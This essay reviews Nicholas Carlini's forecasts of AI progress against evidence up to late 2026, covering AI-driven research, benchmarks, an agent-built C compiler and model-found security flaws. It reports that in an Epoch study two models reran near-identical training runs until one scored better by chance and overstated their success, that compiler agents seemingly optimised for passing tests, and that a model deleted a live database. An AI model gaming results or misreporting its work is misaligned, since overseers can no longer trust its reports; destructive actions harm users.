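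Raffel's comparison with aircraft deals with this better. Airliners grew faster and larger for decades until the Boeing 747 of the 1960s, and many people expected supersonic travel to come next. Airlines had plenty of paying passengers, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel suspects that many users of language models will likewise settle for one that is good enough. He describes how Anthropic's Fable built an entire testing system to make a two-line fix to a web page, and he thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. Meanwhile, the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If users settle while computing needs keep falling, the result would be Carlini's plateau, in which models keep getting cheaper but only somewhat better, even if investors never panic.

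The objection to Raffel is that his examples are tasks models already do well. People don't need a stronger model for a taco recipe, but a company might pay a great deal for one that could replace a research team.

### The signs by December 2026

Carlini named a sign for each future. He would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if, within a year or two, no paper or product showed how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. DeepSeek had arguably shown how to do this before he wrote the essay. It used an intermediate model's answers to train R1, and R1's reasoning to train smaller models, which outperformed their ordinary versions.

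This sign was likely to appear either way, so seeing it is only weak evidence of growth. Suppose someone considers growth and a plateau equally likely, and thinks such a method has a 99% chance of appearing by 2027 if growth is coming and a 90% chance if it is not. Seeing the method raises their probability of growth only from 50% to 52%, though its absence by 2027 would have lowered it to 9%.

Whether models can do the research themselves is a better test, and the evidence on that is mixed. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, Carlini's employer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR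 includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research more openly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the study measured how much of that computing a model needed to match the best expert on each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about $280 per attempt,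 compared with $9,100 for a person.

On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be real because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a small advantage in skill can save many hours in reaching the same score. The slower trend matters more to someone who cares about the quality of the final result rather than how soon it arrives.

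Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the 540 model submissions they classified, but none contained a component that was absent from the existing literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the result may reflect the short tasks more than any weakness of the models. More worryingly, the models' efficiency roughly halved on four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, as often happens in real research. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

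*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after Epoch adjusted for the method's slower training, and Fable's gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated their success. Newer models that already knew about SDPO also failed to match it.

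Epoch set a much higher standard than Jaffe and Sherburn did. It compared the models with a published method, and many human ideas fail before they reach publication, whereas the experts in *TasteVal* worked under the same limits as the models. Owen and Bye's result shows that these models could not replace a successful research project, but it does not show that an average researcher with the same budget would have done better.

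In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Models also remain weak at judging research before anyone has done it. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 picked the same safety proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

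So AI is probably speeding up AI research, mainly where a computer can score the results. This is much stronger evidence for the growth scenario than Carlini had in March 2025, but people still have to choose the questions and catch the mistakes.

If progress plateaued, Carlini expected more releases like GPT-4.5, in which a larger model brought only small gains and further training did not greatly improve it. The small gains from larger models may have appeared for a while. In early 2026, AI Futures guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had yet completed a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5. But further training did greatly improve models. Reinforcement learning produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and by late 2026 models were proving famous conjectures.

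That source of progress could also run short. METR measures the longest tasks that models can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of all computing. A company that devotes 1% of its computing to this training can expand it fiftyfold while increasing its total computing by only half. After that, it can expand the training only about as fast as its total computing. The slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026, when METR still found exponential improvement on some tasks, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

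Carlini's other sign of a plateau was funding drying up within a year or two, perhaps because the public tired of hype. Funding has grown instead. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment and Anthropic $30 billion, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster IPO". Carlini expected rounds of tens to hundreds of billions whether or not models kept improving greatly, so by his own standard these rounds are weak evidence of progress. He thought only rounds of hundreds of billions to trillions would require clear benefits to society and investors, and OpenAI's is just short of that range.

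### Forecasters who commit themselves further

Carlini's window of three to five years closes between March 2028 and March 2030. Other forecasters have named dates inside and outside it. The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Their organisation, AI Futures, later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, it moved the leap to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which nearly matches Carlini's window.

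Kokotajlo's and Lifland's personal forecasts have moved a good deal. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks their median dates for an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both moved about a year and a half earlier, because models were completing longer tasks sooner than expected and new coding agents had impressed them. FutureSearch, which had been more cautious, moved from 2032 to 2031. Swings this large suggest that the evidence does not yet fix the date firmly, though forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into AI Futures' model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

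The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast by more. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, the field where answers are easiest to check. Kirgis and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that other research will advance as quickly.

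The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published the same month. He gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil follows Carlini's advice more closely than the essay does, because he takes both an early breakthrough and a long wait seriously and gives numbers that others can score. Carlini says only that each of his futures has a "very real probability".

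Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether capability alone will determine which future arrives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect models to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of the effects. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had already listed the sources of delay: someone has to build products around a new ability, companies have to change how they work, and regulators have to be satisfied. Carlini's description of a plateau combines modest gains in ability with a world order that stays intact, but one could occur without the other. By March 2030, models might outperform experts at most intellectual work while most workplaces have barely begun to reorganise around them.

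## Carlini's work and views after the essay

Carlini's March essay was about which future AI will bring. In October 2025 he gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling about what researchers should do while nobody knows, and on 19 November he published an extended version as *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025). In the March essay he had promised a third part about risks "in a month or so". The keynote came seven months later and covers much of that topic, but Carlini never presents it as part 3. He cites the March essay only for its claim that a plateau and very rapid progress are both plausible.

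The keynote covers only harms that arise because language models work. Some of these harms have already begun. Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs, so its owner can outbid nearby households and push up their bills. Programmers have connected a model to a company's live database without checking its work, and the model has deleted the data. Parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Other harms are more speculative, such as help with making biological weapons, or models that consistently act to cause harm. Carlini mostly disagrees with people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but he thinks critics should answer their arguments instead of dismissing them as science fiction.

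### Choosing what to work on

Carlini compares the two camps in AI safety to people protesting against a coal power station, where the neighbours object to the soot and others object to climate change. He thinks both have a point. How much each kind of harm matters for language models depends on how capable the models become. He would advise researchers against working on the far-out risks if he knew that the models would plateau within a year or so, but would want more attention on those risks if he knew that in two years the models could do any task a person can. He doesn't know, so he wants people working on both kinds of harm.

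This conclusion needs another step, because uncertainty alone does not favour a mixture. Present harms continue in both futures, while work on extreme risks pays off mainly if progress is rapid. Suppose a year of work on present harms is worth 1 unit in either future, and a year of work on extreme risks is worth b units if progress is rapid and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of rapid progress, extreme risks are the better choice when

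p × b > 1

If p is 10%, someone should spend every year on extreme risks if they think b is 50, but none if they think it is 5. A mixture makes sense if each extra researcher on a problem achieves less than the one before, or if different people suit different problems.

Carlini relies on the second reason. He says that researchers are not interchangeable, and that nobody could assign him an arbitrary problem and expect work of the same quality. He also thinks that progress on either kind of harm currently helps with the other. Above all, he wants to recruit people who now make models more capable, rather than move safety researchers from one camp to the other. After a brief look through the conference's papers, he estimated that 80% were about improving models and only 10% to 20% were about safety, depending on how generously he counted. More recruits would ease the competition between the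 camps, although each would still have to choose a problem.

He accepts that the two camps may come into conflict later. Some people would like every computer chip to report its computations to a government, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. People who expect everyone to die otherwise would consider this a reasonable sacrifice, while others would find it authoritarian.

Carlini also recommends writing "if-then" statements in advance. In his example, he supports releasing models openly as long as they cannot easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. The March essay had asked sceptics to name a result that would change their minds. An if-then statement also commits them to a response, which makes it harder to admit the result and carry on as before. In Carlini's example, though, someone would have to detect the dangerous ability before release,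 because nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that define it, are public. People who modify the model afterwards may also bring out abilities that the tests missed.

By November 2025, Carlini was spending about half his time on risks that he would once have classed as science fiction. Two or three years earlier, he had spent almost all of it on problems such as adversarial examples and data poisoning. The newer work included measuring how well models could automate attacks on computer systems, and within months such attacks were no longer a speculative risk.

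### Two benchmark figures

Carlini cites GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, as evidence of how fast models are improving. The best models scored 55% in 2024 and 92% by November 2025, so their error rate fell from 45% to 8%, a factor of 5.6, which Carlini rounds up to six. GPT-4.5, which he had treated in March as a sign of diminishing returns, had scored 71.4%. Within nine months of its release, the best models made less than a third as many errors as it had.

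Carlini doubts that GPQA measures what people use it to measure. It covers only biology, physics and chemistry, and only in English, yet people cite it as evidence that models are "graduate-level" in general. More importantly, its questions were written for humans, and a question that separates good students from weak ones may not do the same for language models. The error ratio is also a problematic measure, because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors but adds only one correct answer in a hundred. Once models score close to 100%, the test can no longer show whether they are still improving.

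His second figure is weaker. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests how well models find known security flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model scored about 13% in the paper introducing the benchmark. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 later scored 66%, but with thirty attempts at each flaw. Carlini argues that the extra attempts are fair because an attacker can easily tell when one has worked and can keep trying.

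That makes 66% a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could do, but a poor measure of how much the models had improved. If the 13% came from single attempts, the older model's score after thirty attempts would depend on how much its findings varied. With an independent 13% chance of finding each flaw on every attempt, it would have found 1 − 0.87³⁰, or about 98% of them, more than Sonnet 4.5 did. If it found the same 13% every time, its score would still have been 13%. The older model was probably somewhere between these extremes, so one can't tell from the two scores how much of the rise came from better models and how much from more attempts.

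Scores also depend on the software around a model. In *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini recalls a benchmark on which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored about 40%. When he replaced the original software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the same model scored about 92%. An early score may therefore understate what a model can do and make later progress look faster than it was.

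### A compiler for $20,000

Carlini has since tested models on a much larger task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published on 5 February 2026, he describes asking 16 agents running Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and created a small file to mark its task as taken. When it finished, it merged its changes into the shared version, and a loop started a new session. No agent managed the others, and none had access to the internet.

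Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions and produced a compiler of 100,000 lines, at a total cost of just under $20,000. They generated about 1,400 tokens for each line of the finished compiler, so it is a small fraction of what they wrote. It can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

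The compiler also has serious gaps. On ordinary PC processors, it relies on the established compiler GCC for the code that starts Linux, because its own version exceeds 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its tools for the last steps of producing a program were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

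The agents wrote the code without supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests that guided them. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random selection. If Linux then failed, the bug involved the files in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug. This worked only because a correct compiler already existed to compare against, and most new software has no such reference.

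Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, examined the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He considers that remarkable because the agents had to keep many connected parts consistent. But several design choices suggest to him that the agents were working to pass the tests, and the project's list of reported bugs appears to confirm that the compiler does badly on code outside those tests. He found nothing novel in it. He thinks the model had learned from LLVM and GCC and had in effect translated large parts of them into another programming language.

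The compiler is therefore good evidence that models can carry out a large, well-understood project cheaply, but not that they can surpass experts. Its most telling feature may be how quickly it became possible. Carlini had given the same task to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first of these could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program. Carlini had not expected Opus 4.6's result to be "anywhere near possible so early in 2026". As he had for years before the essay, he underestimated progress, even though he now worked at the company that made the model and had adopted wide error bars.

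### "Better vulnerability researchers than me"

In November Carlini had predicted that models would soon find and exploit unknown security flaws. The part about finding them came true within three months. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude to find 500 such flaws, mostly in open-source software that automated tools had been testing for years. Carlini presented some of this work at a security conference in March and discussed it in the podcast soon afterwards.

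One of his slides compared Claude's ability with his own. On the podcast he said, "I said the models are better vulnerability researchers than me." He said he would still beat the model if both had equal time with 300 lines of self-contained code, and added, "I'm still more intelligent than the model". But he could never read every file in Linux and must rely on intuition about where to look, while a model can look everywhere, and it doesn't matter if half of that work is wasted. One of the flaws the model found in Linux was 22 years old.

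This claim is narrower than the slide suggests, but it still matters for the essay's prediction about human experts. Employers and attackers care about how many flaws are found and how much finding them costs, and a system less intelligent than a human expert can find more flaws for less money. Carlini also said that he could understand every flaw after reading the model's report. None resembled the moves of AlphaGo, the Go program that surprised human masters with ideas they would not have considered.

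The second half of the prediction had only begun to come true. Opus 4.6 turned a flaw in the Firefox browser into a working attack once or twice in about 500 attempts, and Carlini thought a person could do it much better and faster. Repairing flaws was also harder than finding them, because a repair must not break anything else and the software's developers must review it. Until models improve at repairs too, defenders may learn about flaws faster than they can fix them.

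### How far to trust an employee's account

Anthropic pays Carlini, sells the models he describes, and benefits when people believe they are powerful, so even a warning about their dangers can work as an advertisement. Carlini admits in the keynote that he would gain financially if language models succeed, and says readers should consider this when judging his opinion. He believes he would resign if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits. He is honest about his financial interest, but disclosing it doesn't remove it. He also chooses which projects to write about, and readers cannot tell how many less impressive ones he left out.

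The compiler holds up well against this objection, because Anthropic published the source code and Lattner could judge it himself. His criticisms largely match the faults that Carlini had already listed. The evidence on security flaws is more mixed. Carlini says that Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 122 inputs that crashed the browser, and that Mozilla confirmed every one as a real bug. Mozilla considered about 22 of them serious enough for an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, so 122 would be misleading as a count of dangerous flaws. Carlini also had not yet properly measured how many flaws a model finds as it makes more passes over the same code.

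Some support has come from outside Anthropic. One of the podcast's hosts, who works on Google's Chrome browser, said that Chrome had received more than twice as many bug reports by 19 March as in all of February. That figure measures only the number of reports, many of which may be wrong. Better evidence came in April, when Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quoted an outside account of good reports arriving in large numbers. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further, predicting in an article that agents would soon do much of the most important work in the field. His is an expert's opinion, but it is only partly independent, because he is another of the podcast's hosts, he used to work with Carlini, and the interview partly inspired his article, as Willison (2026) notes.

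Outside researchers also helped check a later result from Anthropic, Carlini's employer. In July 2026 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic found the attacks with a newer model called Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers, who had good reason to look for a mistake, helped to verify the result on their scheme. Two Anthropic researchers had needed almost a month to become confident in that result.

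Readers can accept the central claim, that models can find important flaws experts had missed, without trusting Carlini. But they have to take his word for how the model compares with him, because nobody has tested the two under equal conditions.

### Carlini's position in 2026

Carlini's expectations for the near future became firmer during his first year at Anthropic. In November 2025 he still said he could not tell which future was coming, and he answered the question in his title with "I don't know". In the March podcast, he did not see the improvement ending in the following 6 to 12 months. He also said that "scaling works", which he had not wanted to believe, and that it appeared likely to continue for the foreseeable future. He expected other fields to face the same upheaval as computer security, though he said he was no expert in them.

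At the end of the podcast, he said that the world would look quite different in a few years. When a host replied that it had already been changing in a matter of months, he agreed that he needed to "recalibrate to months". He was referring to how soon people will notice large changes, and he gave no date by which models would surpass experts at most intellectual work. His remark is compatible with his belief in an eventual limit, and even with the essay's plateau, which could begin after another year or two of growth. But he no longer treated an immediate stall as a serious possibility.

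It is unclear whether Carlini carried out the review he had planned for the end of his first year at Anthropic, or what he concluded. He was still at the company in April 2026, when he appeared in Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026). In June, after US export controls had taken Anthropic's newest models offline, Willison relayed a report that Carlini was one of three employees meeting the Commerce Department in Washington. His staying does not show when he now expects powerful models to arrive. He had listed staying as an option from the start, and his main reason for joining was the chance to influence such models before their release, which becomes a stronger reason if he expects them sooner.
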